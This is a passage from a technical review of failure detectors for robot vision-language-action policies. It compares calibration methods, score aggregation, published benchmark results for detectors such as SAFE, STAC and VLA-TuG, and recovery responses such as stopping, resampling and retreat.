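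### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound limits false alarms only on successes like those in the calibration set. Agia and colleagues note that their bound does not guarantee that the alarm will catch a failure, or that it will stay silent when the robot succeeds in unfamiliar conditions. A monitor that output random numbers would satisfy the bound, and at a 10% target it would catch about 10% of failures.

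New tasks break exchangeability, just as new lighting or objects do. *SAFE* calibrates its threshold on successes from tasks the probe has seen, then applies it to unseen tasks. If scores are higher on an unseen task for harmless reasons, the false alarm rate can rise to any level without any sign in the calibration data.

An alarm threshold may come out too low for new rollouts if it is calibrated on the novelty detector's training data, because a network's errors tend to be smaller on data it has trained on. Römer and colleagues used the same successful rollouts for both training and calibration. They acknowledge that the proof requires separate sets, but report that sharing one set worked well in practice.

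### Combining scores over time

Let z_t be the score at policy call t. The studies combine scores in four ways:

| Method | Value compared with the threshold |
|---|---|
| Single step | $S_t = z_t$ |
| Sliding window of w calls | $S_t = z_t + z_{t-1} + \dots + z_{t-w+1}$ |
| Running sum | $S_t = S_{t-1} + z_t$ |
| CUSUM | $S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - \mu_0 - c\sigma)$ |

CUSUM (cumulative sum), introduced in 1954, adds up how far each score exceeds the normal level μ_0 plus a slack of c standard deviations σ, and resets to zero whenever the total would turn negative. The total stays near zero for ordinary scores and climbs when scores stay high. Rao and colleagues used c = 0.25 and estimated μ_0 and σ from the same 50 successes that set the threshold. A strict proof would require estimating them from separate rollouts, but reusing the successes should have little effect because only two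 numbers are fitted.

A small example shows how the methods differ. In a successful rollout of 15 calls, the score is 1 except for a single spike to 4. To keep the arithmetic simple, each method's threshold is its peak value on this rollout alone. The window covers five calls, and CUSUM has a normal level of 1 and a slack of 0.5. Two more rollouts last 30 calls each: a failure in which the score rises from 1 to 2 at call 10 and stays there, and a slow success in which the score stays at 1.

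| Method | Threshold | Alarm in the failure | Alarm in the slow success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 4 | None | None |
| Sliding window | 8 | Call 13 | None |
| Running sum | 18 | Call 14 | Call 19 |
| CUSUM | 2.5 | Call 15 | None |

The single-step alarm misses the failure because one harmless spike raised its threshold too high. The running-sum alarm catches the failure, but it would also sound at call 19 of any rollout with ordinary scores, so it is partly responding to how long the rollout has run.

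This fits Römer and colleagues' finding that running sums catch failures mainly because failed rollouts last longer. When they replaced STAC's sliding window with a running sum, accuracy could go up, especially on tasks where failed rollouts were much longer than successful ones, but the alarms came much later.

CUSUM reduces but does not remove the advantage that long rollouts have in reaching the threshold. Rao and colleagues consider it a strength that a mild rise keeps adding up over a long failing rollout. But a longer rollout also gives random fluctuations more chances to reach the threshold. On LIBERO, π0.5's successes lasted 15.5 chunks on average, while its failures ran to a limit of 28, 30 or 52 chunks.

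Römer and colleagues report that single-step alarms flagged most successful rollouts and sounded only slightly earlier than alarms with a window. That result depends partly on the threshold they used for this comparison, which treats every call separately and so gave a single-step alarm a new chance to go off at each call. A threshold based on the peak value from each whole rollout would have kept false alarms low on familiar successes, but would also have missed more failures.

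No single window length suits every score. In the tests, the best window was one call for the novelty detector RND, 15 for STAC and 45 for action-chunk entropy. These values were selected by performance on the test rollouts, so the published results are somewhat optimistic for every method. Push-T rollouts have at most 38 calls, so on that task the 45-call window made the entropy score a running sum over the whole rollout.

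### Constant and time-varying thresholds

A constant threshold has to be higher than the peak score of a normal rollout. If the score normally peaks when the gripper closes, the alarm will be insensitive while the arm approaches the object. A threshold that changes over time can be lower during the approach and higher at the grasp.

The conformal version is a band, which *SAFE* uses. It splits the calibration successes into two groups. The first gives the average score μ(t) at each time, and b(t) sets how wide the band should be at that time. For each rollout i in the second group, the engineer computes one number, its largest scaled deviation above the average:

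$$R_i = \max_t \frac{S_i(t) - \mu(t)}{b(t)}$$

The conformal rule then picks q from these numbers, and the threshold at time t is μ(t) + q·b(t). The false alarm guarantee still holds because each rollout again contributes a single number. However, splitting 20 successes equally leaves only ten for choosing q, which is too few for a 5% target.

Römer and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that sets the threshold at each time to the average plus a fixed number of standard deviations, which is 1.28 for a nominal 10% target. Because this rule allows about 10% false alarms at every call, it doesn't guarantee that rate over a whole rollout. They used it for FIPER's headline results. FIPER raises an alarm only when two scores are high at once. The table compares its results under the three thresholds, averaged over five tasks and the ten targets.

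| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Detection time, caught failures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, conformal | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Band, conformal | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Separate at each time, no guarantee | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |

The targets average 5.5%, so even the two conformal thresholds produced more than twice as many false alarms as intended. Römer and colleagues attribute the excess to test rollouts with unfamiliar objects and positions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. They also conclude that conformal thresholds are better for detecting failures than for predicting them. But the threshold without a guarantee is simply lower, and a conformal band with a 35% target would presumably also raise alarms earlier and more often. A fair test would compare detection times at equal false alarm rates.

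The band caught more failures than the constant threshold, and its false alarm rate was only three points higher, so varying the threshold over time seems to help. It helps less when the policy does things in a different order or at a different pace. If a robot pauses for a few seconds before grasping, its grasp is compared with the moment when other rollouts were already lifting the object. Römer and colleagues say this is why time-varying thresholds raised more false alarms when the policy succeeded in unfamiliar conditions.

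Rao and colleagues argue that such thresholds stop working late in long tasks. Failed rollouts usually run longer than successful ones, so beyond a certain point there are no calibration data. Implementations instead repeat each success's final score, which turns the band into a flat line. For π0.5 on LIBERO, the longest of 50 successes lasted about 38 chunks, and 53% of failures ran longer. Across the eight simulated combinations of policy and benchmark, the share was 26–55%. Steps beyond the longest success made up 4–19% of all decision steps in failed rollouts.

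A band calibrated on 50 successes has no data past the end of the longest one, but this gap does little harm to the false alarm rate. By the rank argument, at most one new success in 51 should outlast all 50. The gap does make late failures harder to detect. However, a rollout that has outlasted 50 successes is suspicious whatever its score, and an alarm that sounded at that point would go off in no more than 2% of similar successes. Rao and colleagues ran every detector in their main comparison with CUSUM and a constant threshold, so their results don't show how much a band would have lost.

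### Bounding missed failures as well

To promise anything about missed failures, calibration needs examples of them. Podolinsky and colleagues collected these for their VLA-TuG probe and used a general method called Learn-then-Test. The engineer sets two targets: a maximum false alarm rate α and a minimum early true positive rate β, which counts only alarms at or before the failure onset. The method then works as follows:

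1. List candidate thresholds. VLA-TuG uses 181.
2. For each one, count the false alarms among the calibration successes and the failures with no alarm by the onset.
3. Calculate how likely so few false alarms would be if the true rate were exactly α, and how likely so few misses would be if the true miss rate were 1 − β. Keep the larger of these two probabilities.
4. Accept the threshold if that probability is very small. VLA-TuG requires 0.0025, because it starts searching from 40 places in the list and divides a 10% risk of error among them. Each search moves up the list and stops at the first threshold that fails.
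5. From the accepted thresholds, take the one that caught the most calibration failures early. If none passed, abstain, meaning that the method returns no threshold.

With at least 90% probability over the choice of calibration rollouts, every accepted threshold meets both the false alarm and early detection targets on similar rollouts. This is stronger than the conformal guarantee, which holds only on average, but it requires a wide safety margin. With 80 successful calibration rollouts, a threshold passes a 20% false alarm target only if it raises at most six false alarms (7.5%). For a 10% target, the limit is one. The same threshold must also catch enough failures early, so often no threshold passes when the targets are strict.

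Podolinsky and colleagues tested this in 14 runs on LIBERO-X, with different splits of seen and unseen tasks. For each false alarm target, they report the highest early-detection target that the method could certify in at least half of the runs. On seen tasks, both targets held in every certified run. The last two columns give the share of certified runs in which each target held on unseen tasks.

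| False alarm target | Early-detection target | Runs certified | False alarm target held, unseen | Early-detection target held, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 75% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 80% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% |

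The certified early-detection rates are modest. An operator who accepts false alarms in a fifth of successes is guaranteed to catch about a third of failures in time, and this guarantee is available in only half of the runs.

For false alarm targets of 15% and above, the conformal threshold on peaks met the target in 57–71% of runs on seen tasks and 0–21% on unseen ones. The band met it in 50–79% and 0–29%, respectively. Podolinsky and colleagues say that such methods can give a false sense of safety, which is a fair warning for unseen tasks. But if a threshold meets its target only on average, its false alarm rate should exceed the target in a little under half of runs, so meeting it in 57% of runs on seen tasks is close to what the theory predicts.

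Much of the difference comes from the safety margin. With a 20% target, Learn-then-Test produced false alarms in 15.5% of successes on unseen tasks and caught 37% of failures early. With a 10% target, the conformal threshold on peaks produced false alarms in 15.6% of successes and caught 35% of failures early, so an engineer could get much the same robustness by giving the simpler method a stricter target. Learn-then-Test also bounds missed failures and clearly signals when the data can't support the requested guarantee.

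Calibration also needs a lot of data. Each LIBERO-X run had 66–90 successes and 92–120 failures for calibration, and every failure needed a labelled onset. The real-robot runs had only 12–14 calibration successes each, and in half of them this was too few to certify any pair of targets.

### How many alarms are real

When failures are rare, even a 10% false alarm rate can make most alarms false, as the earlier π0.5 example showed. The same calculation helps in choosing a target. Suppose 5% of rollouts fail, the alarm catches 85% of failures, and it sounds in 10% of successes. Out of 1,000 rollouts:

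| | Rollouts | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 42.5 |
| Successes | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 137.5 |

Only 42.5 of the 137.5 alarms are real, or 31%, and an operator might well start to ignore them.

At the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 4.5% for half of the alarms to be real. Conformal calibration needs at least 22 successful rollouts to support that target. A higher threshold would also catch fewer failures, so the score itself may have to improve.

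The failure rate also matters when reading published guarantees. Podolinsky and colleagues use their false alarm target of 20% and early-detection target of 35% to derive a lower bound on the share of alarms that are real. The bound is 71%, but the policy failed in 58% of their LIBERO-X rollouts. For a robot that fails 5% of the time, the same targets would give a bound of only 8%.

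## How spread and probes compare on the same rollouts

The share of failures an alarm catches depends on its threshold. A fair comparison therefore tests every detector on the same rollouts, either at the same false alarm rate or with a measure that needs no threshold. Four of the papers described so far compare detectors this way, but they differ in most other respects.

| Comparison | Policies | Rollouts for training a probe | Chunks sampled per call | Measure |
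|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | OpenVLA, π0-FAST, π0 and a π0 reimplementation | About 200 | 10 | ROC-AUC at the length of the shortest rollout |
| Rao and colleagues | π0.5, SmolVLA, GR00T N1.7, VLA-JEPA | 32 (6 on the real robot) | 32 (16 on the real robot) | Failures caught at a 10% false alarm target |
| Huang and colleagues | π0, OpenVLA, GR00T, π0.5 | Up to 35 per task | 1 in the main comparison | ROC-AUC over the first quarter of the rollout |
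| Podolinsky and colleagues | π0.5, GR00T N1.7 | About 230 on LIBERO-10, 1,000–1,400 on LIBERO-X | 10, for STAC only | Failures caught by their onset |

Each paper introduces a new detector, compares it with the authors' own runs of older detectors, and finds that the new one has the highest average.

### Ten samples against a trained probe

*SAFE* gives the most direct test because it scores the spread of ten sampled chunks and a probe's output on the same unseen tasks. The table gives ROC-AUC multiplied by 100.

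| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0 reimplementation, SimplerEnv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, MLP version | 73.5 | 80.4 | 73.3 | 84.8 | 78.0 |
| SAFE, LSTM version | 72.5 | 84.5 | 71.1 | 80.1 | 77.0 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine distance) | 69.5 | 84.6 | 70.3 | 71.3 | 73.9 |
| Total variance | 65.4 | 74.5 | 75.2 | 67.9 | 70.8 |
| Cluster entropy | 51.4 | 80.5 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 69.4 |

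The MLP version scores seven points higher than total variance on average, and more than half of that lead comes from SimplerEnv. Each SimplerEnv run held out only one task per robot, so the scores varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 8 points for the MLP version and 16 for total variance. On π0 with LIBERO, total variance beat both probes, though again by less than the variation between runs.

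OpenVLA and π0-FAST output action tokens, so only the π0 and SimplerEnv columns cover flow policies. The MLP version averages 79.0 over those two columns, the LSTM version 75.6, cluster entropy 72.9 and variance 71.6.

Cluster entropy has the lowest average because it scored close to chance on OpenVLA. In the other three settings it averages 75.4, about four points below the MLP version and three above variance. STAC-Single, which compares one chunk with the previous one, averages 73.7 in those three settings. STAC-Single did much worse on a real arm running π0-FAST, where it scored 38 on unseen tasks and the MLP version scored 64.

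### Nine settings at the same false alarm target

Rao and colleagues trained SAFE on 16 successes and 16 failures in each simulated setting. All detectors used the same CUSUM rule, and their false alarm rates in simulation were close to the 10% target, with a median of 9.7%. The table gives the true positive rate.

| Policy and benchmark | Denoising acceleration | SAFE | Action-chunk entropy | STAC |
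|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| VLA-JEPA, LIBERO | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| SmolVLA, RoboCasa | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| GR00T N1.7, RoboCasa | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| VLA-JEPA, RoboCasa | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
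| π0.5, real robot | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Each of the four detectors ranks first in at least one row, and the order of the averages depends heavily on individual rows. Acceleration leads overall only because of the real-robot row, where SAFE had just three successes and three failures to train on. Without that row, SAFE averages 0.67 and acceleration 0.66.

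That setting also favoured detectors that react to a changed scene. An operator staged most of the failures by reaching in and moving things, pulling the tray away, arranging the supplies in an unfamiliar way or covering a wrist camera. The novelty detectors RND and logpZO caught 85% and 89% of these failures, compared with 20–65% in the simulated settings. Detecting failures where the robot misjudges a familiar grasp would be a different test.

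In simulation, SAFE's scores ranged from 0.83 on π0.5 to 0.23 on GR00T N1.7, both with RoboCasa and the same amount of training data. Rao and colleagues leave the causes of such drops to future work, but they suggest that acceleration did poorly on GR00T N1.7 with LIBERO because the policy was badly undertrained and its velocity field was too irregular.

The exact formula used to measure the bend in the denoising path seems to matter little. A simpler score, the straight-line distance from the noise to the finished chunk divided by the length of the path, averaged 0.65.

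Small differences in the table are less certain than the published error bars suggest. Acceleration's score varied by only 0.01–0.03 across five repeats in simulation, but the repeats mostly changed the training and calibration rollouts, while the failures used for scoring stayed largely the same. π0.5 failed about 58 times on LIBERO, so STAC's lead of 0.05 over acceleration amounts to about three rollouts.

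### Early detection with ActProbe

Huang and colleagues compared detectors on the first quarter of each rollout. Each cell in the table gives the ROC-AUC multiplied by 100, first on seen tasks and then on unseen ones. The RoboCasa columns cover single-stage tasks.

| Detector | π0, LIBERO | OpenVLA, LIBERO | GR00T, RoboCasa | π0.5, RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActProbe | 80.1 / 71.4 | 76.3 / 73.8 | 77.4 / 76.3 | 70.0 / 73.8 |
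| SAFE, MLP version | 77.3 / 58.9 | 80.9 / 67.9 | 74.2 / 61.5 | 73.7 / 71.0 |
| SAFE, LSTM version | 78.2 / 59.2 | 75.7 / 55.9 | 70.9 / 61.3 | 74.9 / 73.1 |
| STAC-Single | 65.3 / 65.2 | – | 73.6 / 73.8 | 62.3 / 66.0 |

On seen tasks, ActProbe has no advantage over SAFE's MLP version, averaging 76.0 against 76.5. On unseen tasks, ActProbe averages 73.8 and SAFE's MLP version averages 64.8. STAC-Single isn't trained, so it can't overfit, and its scores barely change between seen and unseen tasks. On the three policies that output chunks, it scores 68.3 on unseen tasks, compared with 63.8 for SAFE's MLP version.

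A smaller test on π0.5 with RoboCasa included the spread of resampled chunks. On unseen tasks, action-chunk entropy scored 61 and the mean squared distance between samples scored 68. Training a small network on either score didn't improve the result. In the main comparison, SAFE's two versions scored 71 and 73 on the same policy and benchmark, so a probe's early advantage over the better spread score was only three to five points.

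The choice of time window may have distorted these results. Huang and colleagues take the highest score within the first quarter of each rollout, and successful LIBERO rollouts end early. If the quarter is measured against each rollout's own length, as the definition suggests, a 200-step success is scored on its first 50 steps and a 400-step failure on its first 100. Any score that grows with time would then tend to be higher for failures, making it look better at detecting them than it is. This could favor both ActProbe, which takes elapsed time as an input, and SAFE's MLP score, which is a running sum.

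The same team also replayed 24 real trials of a humanoid robot picking up a pear or a milk carton. They counted a detector as correct if it sounded an alarm in a failed trial or stayed silent in a successful one. ActProbe was correct in 11 trials, SAFE in 5 and STAC-Single in 1. The better of two fixed rules, always sounding the alarm or never sounding it, would have been correct in at least 12, so none of the three detectors was useful in these trials. All three had learned or set their thresholds in simulation, with a different robot.

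### Alarms that come before the mistake

Podolinsky and colleagues credit an alarm only if it sounds at or before the labelled onset of failure. The table gives the area under their early-detection curve, up to a false alarm rate of 40%, for unseen tasks. "New combinations" are tasks that combine familiar skills and objects in ways that were not in the probe's training data.

| Detector | LIBERO-10, π0.5 | LIBERO-10, GR00T | LIBERO-X, new tasks | LIBERO-X, new combinations | LIBERO-X, new skills | Real arm, GR00T |
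|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 47.9 | 47.4 | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 | 25.8 |
| SAFE, LSTM version | 34.9 | 51.2 | 40.4 | 41.2 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| SAFE, MLP version | 39.9 | 39.2 | 42.3 | 46.2 | 23.5 | 20.2 |
| STAC | 36.4 | 17.5 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 21.5 | – |
| ActProbe | 26.7 | 30.1 | 22.7 | 13.9 | 13.6 | – |

These numbers look low partly because chance is 20 on this scale, not 50. Random, immediate alarms catch a share of failures equal to the false alarm rate x, so the normalised area is

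$$\frac{1}{0.4}\int_0^{0.4} x\,dx = 0.2$$

A random detector that waits before raising an alarm scores lower, because some of its alarms come after the onset. VLA-TuG's 25.8 on the real arm is therefore about 7% of the way from chance to a perfect score. Its standard deviation across the 40 splits was 11.6. SAFE's LSTM version scored nearly the same as VLA-TuG. When the researchers moved every onset one second later, SAFE scored highest.

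VLA-TuG's advantage is clearest on new LIBERO-X skills, where it leads SAFE's LSTM version by nine points. That lead held when the onsets moved by up to two seconds. The two performed equally well on ordinary new tasks.

On unseen LIBERO tasks, SAFE and ActProbe rank in the reverse of the order Huang and colleagues found. The two teams ran different policies on LIBERO and used different measures. ActProbe's elapsed-time input may help explain the reversal. ActProbe learns from whole-rollout labels that late steps usually belong to failures, which can raise its failure score after the mistake has happened. The measure used here gives no credit for such late alarms, so a detector can score below 20 because of them even if it ranks rollouts no worse than chance.

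### Why the rankings disagree

Execution length has the clearest effect. On RoboCasa, π0.5 executed its whole chunk, which left STAC no overlap to compare, so STAC caught only 6% of failures there. Without that setting, STAC's average in the nine-setting test rises from 0.57 to 0.64. STAC-Single scored 66 on π0.5 with RoboCasa when Huang and colleagues left an overlap, so the benchmark wasn't the problem. On the real robot, the chunks overlapped by 11 steps, but the robot requested a new one every five. Plans made so close together may look alike even in a failing rollout, as they did in the original Push-T tests.

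STAC was no better than guessing on π0 with LIBERO when it used ten chunks per call, but with 32 it caught 90% of π0.5's failures on the same family of tasks. The policies and measures also differed, so the extra samples may explain only part of the improvement.

Probes need enough labelled failures, much as spread needs enough sampled actions. The success rates in *SAFE* imply that its probes trained on about 31 failures for π0 with LIBERO, where they performed worse than variance. They had roughly 70 to 100 in each of the other three settings, where the MLP version performed better than variance. Four settings can't establish a cause, but the pattern fits SAFE's poor result with three failures on the real robot.

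Training on more failures doesn't solve the problem of new tasks, however. On LIBERO-X, SAFE trained on roughly 600 to 800 failures, and its LSTM version still fell from 62.5 on seen tasks to 30.1 on new skills. On LIBERO-10 with π0.5, it fell from 75.5 on seen tasks to 34.9 on unseen ones, while STAC, which is untrained, went from 33.8 to 36.4, so the probe's large lead disappeared on unseen tasks.

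Rao and colleagues did not hold out tasks, which probably helped SAFE. Their RoboCasa test pools 18 tasks of varying difficulty, so a probe can score higher by identifying the hard ones. This may explain part of SAFE's score of 0.83 on π0.5.

Even with the same policy and benchmark, the ranking of two detectors can depend on when scoring stops. On unseen LIBERO tasks with π0, *SAFE* scored each rollout up to the length of the shortest one, and its MLP probe beat STAC-Single by 73.3 to 69.4. Huang and colleagues stopped at the first quarter, and the probe scored 58.9 to STAC-Single's 65.2. The nine-setting test instead credits alarms at any point up to the time limit. In simulation, Acceleration typically raised an alarm 18 to 34 chunks before that limit, but the robot may already have made its mistake by then.

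Tuning also differed between the papers. For π0 on LIBERO, *SAFE* searched 135 configurations of its LSTM probe and two of total variance. It chose among them using the same rollouts it used to report seen-task results, so those results are probably too high, especially for the probe. Huang and colleagues ran SAFE with its default settings. Podolinsky and colleagues searched 12 configurations for each version of SAFE, but gave it activations from the vision-language backbone instead of the action layers it was designed for.

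Because authors have an interest in their own method, the results for everyone else's are more informative. They also serve as partial replications:

- In the nine-setting test, SAFE averaged 0.64, ahead of entropy at 0.58 and STAC at 0.57.
- On the five simulated sets of unseen tasks in the onset-based test, SAFE's LSTM version averaged 40 and STAC 26.
- In the first quarter of the rollout, STAC-Single beat both versions of SAFE on unseen tasks for two of the three policies that output chunks.

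Probes therefore have a modest overall advantage over spread and plan comparison, but it isn't reliable enough to assume for a new policy. Spread has had fewer direct tests than this list might suggest. The onset-based comparison includes neither variance nor entropy, and none of the four papers tests velocity-field disagreement, Römer and colleagues' ensemble method.

### Choosing a signal

The table is a starting point, but because the results vary so much, an engineer should still compare two or three candidates on rollouts of the actual robot, at the same false alarm rate and with some tasks held out.

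| Conditions | Signal to try first | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow policy, no labelled failures, no time for extra samples | Denoising acceleration | Caught 40–94% of failures in the tests by Rao and colleagues | Misses confident mistakes and small errors of precision |
| No labelled failures, time for about 30 samples, overlapping chunks | STAC | Caught 49–90% in the simulated settings with an overlap | Misses consistent failures and may miss more when the robot replans very often |
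| Robot executes the whole chunk before replanning | A probe, or acceleration if there are no labelled failures | Caught 83% and 49% for π0.5 on RoboCasa, against 30% for entropy | Rests on one policy and benchmark |
| Dozens of labelled failures from the tasks the robot will perform | A probe such as SAFE | Usually ahead of spread on familiar tasks | Can learn which tasks are hard instead of what failure looks like |
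| Labelled failures, but new tasks after deployment | A probe alongside an untrained score | Both versions of SAFE lost more than half their score on new skills in the tests by Podolinsky and colleagues | Needs held-out tasks to show whether the probe still helps |
| Closed model that exposes only its actions | ActProbe, or STAC-Single without labelled failures | ActProbe scored 71–76 early in unseen tasks in the tests by Huang and colleagues | ActProbe did poorly when alarms had to come before the onset |
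| Alarm must come before the mistake | A probe trained on the steps before the onset, such as VLA-TuG | Scored 39–48 on unseen simulated tasks, where chance is at most 20 | Needs onset labels and was close to chance on new real-robot tasks |
| Main risk is a moved object or a blocked camera | logpZO or RND | Caught 85–89% of mostly staged failures on a real robot | Raises alarms over harmless changes and caught only 20–65% in simulation |
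| Enough memory and compute for a second trained copy | Velocity-field disagreement | Beat entropy and novelty detectors in its authors' tests | No result against a probe in these four comparisons |
| Main risk is a misread instruction | A probe on the vision-language layers | The error arises before the actions, so their spread may not show it | None of the four comparisons scores this failure separately |

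## Combining signals and responding to an alarm

Measures of spread raise false alarms when a robot has several good routes, and novelty detectors raise them when something harmless in the scene is new. An alarm that requires both high spread and novelty stays silent when only one is present, so it avoids many of these false alarms but also misses some failures. For example, it misses a robot reaching for the wrong mug in a new kitchen if its sampled actions vary little.

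### Requiring both alarms or accepting either

Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of failures and raise false alarms in 10% of successes, and their errors are independent. Requiring both alarms catches 64% of failures with 1% false alarms. Accepting either catches 96% with 19% false alarms. Real detectors are rarely independent, so the actual rates depend on how often both catch the same failures and raise false alarms on the same successes.

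FIPER combines action-chunk entropy with random network distillation on the observations. Römer and colleagues tested both rules on their five tasks. The detection times in the table include only failures that were detected.

| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes left undisturbed | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | Time-varying, no guarantee | 92% | 56% | 74% | 0.25 |
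| Both alarms | Time-varying, no guarantee | 91% | 65% | 78% | 0.30 |
| Either alarm | Time-varying, no guarantee | 100% | 5% | 53% | 0.02 |
| Either alarm | Constant, conformal | 93% | 43% | 68% | 0.20 |

Adding the novelty check to entropy avoided false alarms in nine more of every hundred successes and missed only one more failure, so most failures on these tasks did show both signs. But about four-fifths of the average accuracy gain came from the chair task, where accuracy rose from 80% to 96%. On each of the other four tasks, it rose by at most three points.

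Accepting either alarm with the time-varying threshold is useless because it interrupts 95% of successful rollouts. Römer and colleagues suggest accepting either alarm with the constant threshold when a failure could endanger people or damage expensive equipment. Compared with requiring both alarms, this warns about a third sooner and catches two more of every hundred failures. However, it also interrupts 22 more of every hundred successful rollouts, which is a serious drawback unless interruptions do very little harm.

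If each signal has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, requiring both to fire keeps that bound, while accepting either raises it to 10%.

Accepting an alarm from either detector makes more sense when each catches failures that the other misses. Sentinel pairs STAC with a vision-language model for this reason. The model receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. In tests where most failures involved a lack of progress, Agia and colleagues found that STAC alone caught 44% of failures and the pair caught 93%, with a 7% increase in the false alarm rate. On the real chair-pushing task, the pair caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

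The second detector hurts performance when STAC already catches nearly all failures. In the box-closing tests with mainly erratic failures, STAC alone caught 99% of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised the false alarm rate on successful runs from 6% to 13% and lowered overall accuracy from 96% to 91%.

GPT-4o was also slow, taking 14 seconds on average to respond. If it received a video 10 seconds into the 24-second box-closing task, its answer would arrive just as time ran out. Newer models may respond faster than GPT-4o did in 2024, but this kind of check is still better suited to detecting a stalled arm than an imminent collision.

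### When responding does more good than harm

Catching a failure helps only if the response improves the outcome. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, give a simple formula for this. Let F and S be the shares of rollouts that would fail and succeed without any response. If the response rescues a fraction c of the failures and ruins a fraction b of the successes, the success rate changes by

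$$cF - bS$$

On one of the easier LIBERO suites, π0.5 succeeded 124 times for every failure, so an intervention that turned 1% of those successes into failures would lose more successes than it could gain by rescuing every failure.

A false alarm doesn't always ruin a rollout, so b is usually smaller than the false alarm rate. In the earlier example, 5% of rollouts fail, and the alarm sounds in 85% of failures and 10% of successes. A response that rescues half of the failures it interrupts would raise the success rate as long as it ruins fewer than about 22% of the successes it interrupts.

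The formula counts only completed tasks. If a failure could injure someone, responding to an alarm may be worthwhile even if it lowers the success rate.

### Stopping

Stopping makes sense when the scene is unfamiliar and the next movement could do damage, for instance after someone has covered a camera. It is a poor response when the robot is choosing between two valid routes, because either would have worked.

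Stopping can also be dangerous. An arm that stops suddenly at high speed may drop or swing its load, and if a robot freezes while pouring, the liquid will keep flowing. Engineers therefore need to define a safe stop for each stage of a task. A robot carrying something heavy, for example, may need to lower it before stopping.

How the robot slows down also affects the policy. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues point out that external safety mechanisms alter a diffusion policy's actions in ways that did not occur in training, which can make its behaviour unpredictable. Their filter brakes the robot along the path the policy has already planned.

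### Executing fewer actions before replanning

When the samples agree on the next few movements but diverge later in the chunk, the robot can execute the movements they agree on and then plan again from a new image. *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this using the entropy of several sampled chunks.

*Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* builds on this idea but replaces the samples with the covariance formula for velocity fields. The method computes the remaining variance of each action late in denoising, at s = 0.9. For every h, it averages the variance over the first h actions. It then cuts the chunk where adding one more action raises that average most. This rule needs no alarm threshold because it depends on where uncertainty rises within the chunk, not how high it is.

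The table compares success rates for π0.5. The fixed length was 10 actions on LIBERO-PRO and 25 on RoboCasa. The times are for generating one chunk on LIBERO-PRO.

| How the robot chooses the length | LIBERO-PRO | RoboCasa | Time per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 47.2% | 51.8% | 68 ms |
| Entropy of 20 samples | 48.7% | 47.1% | 583 ms |
| Variance from the velocity field | 49.2% | 52.3% | 204 ms |

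The gains over a fixed length are only two points and half a point. The more useful result may be that the entropy version lost nearly five points on RoboCasa. One possible reason is that entropy can rise when there are several valid ways to do a task. When the robot had to put two moka pots on a stove, it could start with either, and the entropy score rose even though each individual plan was clear. Both adaptive methods succeeded in 75% of attempts at that task, but the velocity-field version needed 15% fewer calls to the policy.

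Replanning sooner can't supply knowledge the policy lacks. It can also weaken STAC, which caught fewer failures on Push-T when the robot replanned more often.

### Resampling

Drawing another chunk is a suitable response when the first was an unlucky draw, for example, one that ended between two valid routes because the denoising steps were too large. If 30% of draws are good, five draws include at least one good chunk 83% of the time, but the robot still needs a way to recognise it.

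Resampling achieves nothing when none of the sampled actions is good. If the policy has misidentified which burner to turn off, every new chunk may move the robot toward the same wrong burner. Tan, Shailesh and colleagues (2026), in *RL²-VLA*, warn that extra samples from one policy may be variants of the same failure. *CCDP* (2025) tries to avoid this repetition by guiding new samples away from actions that have already failed.

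### Retreating

Retreat is a good response when the robot's own mistake has taken it somewhere unfamiliar. If the arm misses a grasp and ends up in an odd position, moving back may return it to a position from which the policy can continue the task.

Ke, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REACH*, combine retreat with guided resampling. A detector flags a recent history that looks unfamiliar, and the policy then uses that history as a negative prompt, an example to steer away from. The supplement, *Explicit Recovery Behavior for Diffusion Policies*, reports these success rates on a real robot:

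| Policy | Opening a drawer | Folding clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion policy | 23% | 28% |
| REACH without the error detector | 26% | 31% |
| REACH with the error detector | 35% | 38% |

Most of the improvement came when the detector was added, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the retreat from that of the guidance that follows it. The robot also made about three times as many attempts at the hardest points of a task. REACH assumes that the robot can undo its actions, but some, such as spilling a drink, can't be undone.

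Landeg and Tambe tested a simpler retreat in simulation. When a probe predicts failure, their Backtrack controller retraces the arm's recent motion and returns control to the unchanged policy. On LIBERO-10, it raised the success rate from 61.0% to 68.4% for SmolVLA, from 85.3% to 92.4% for π0-FAST and from 94.7% to 96.3% for π0.5. With π0.5, the gain was only 0.7 percentage points on the random seeds not used to choose the settings.

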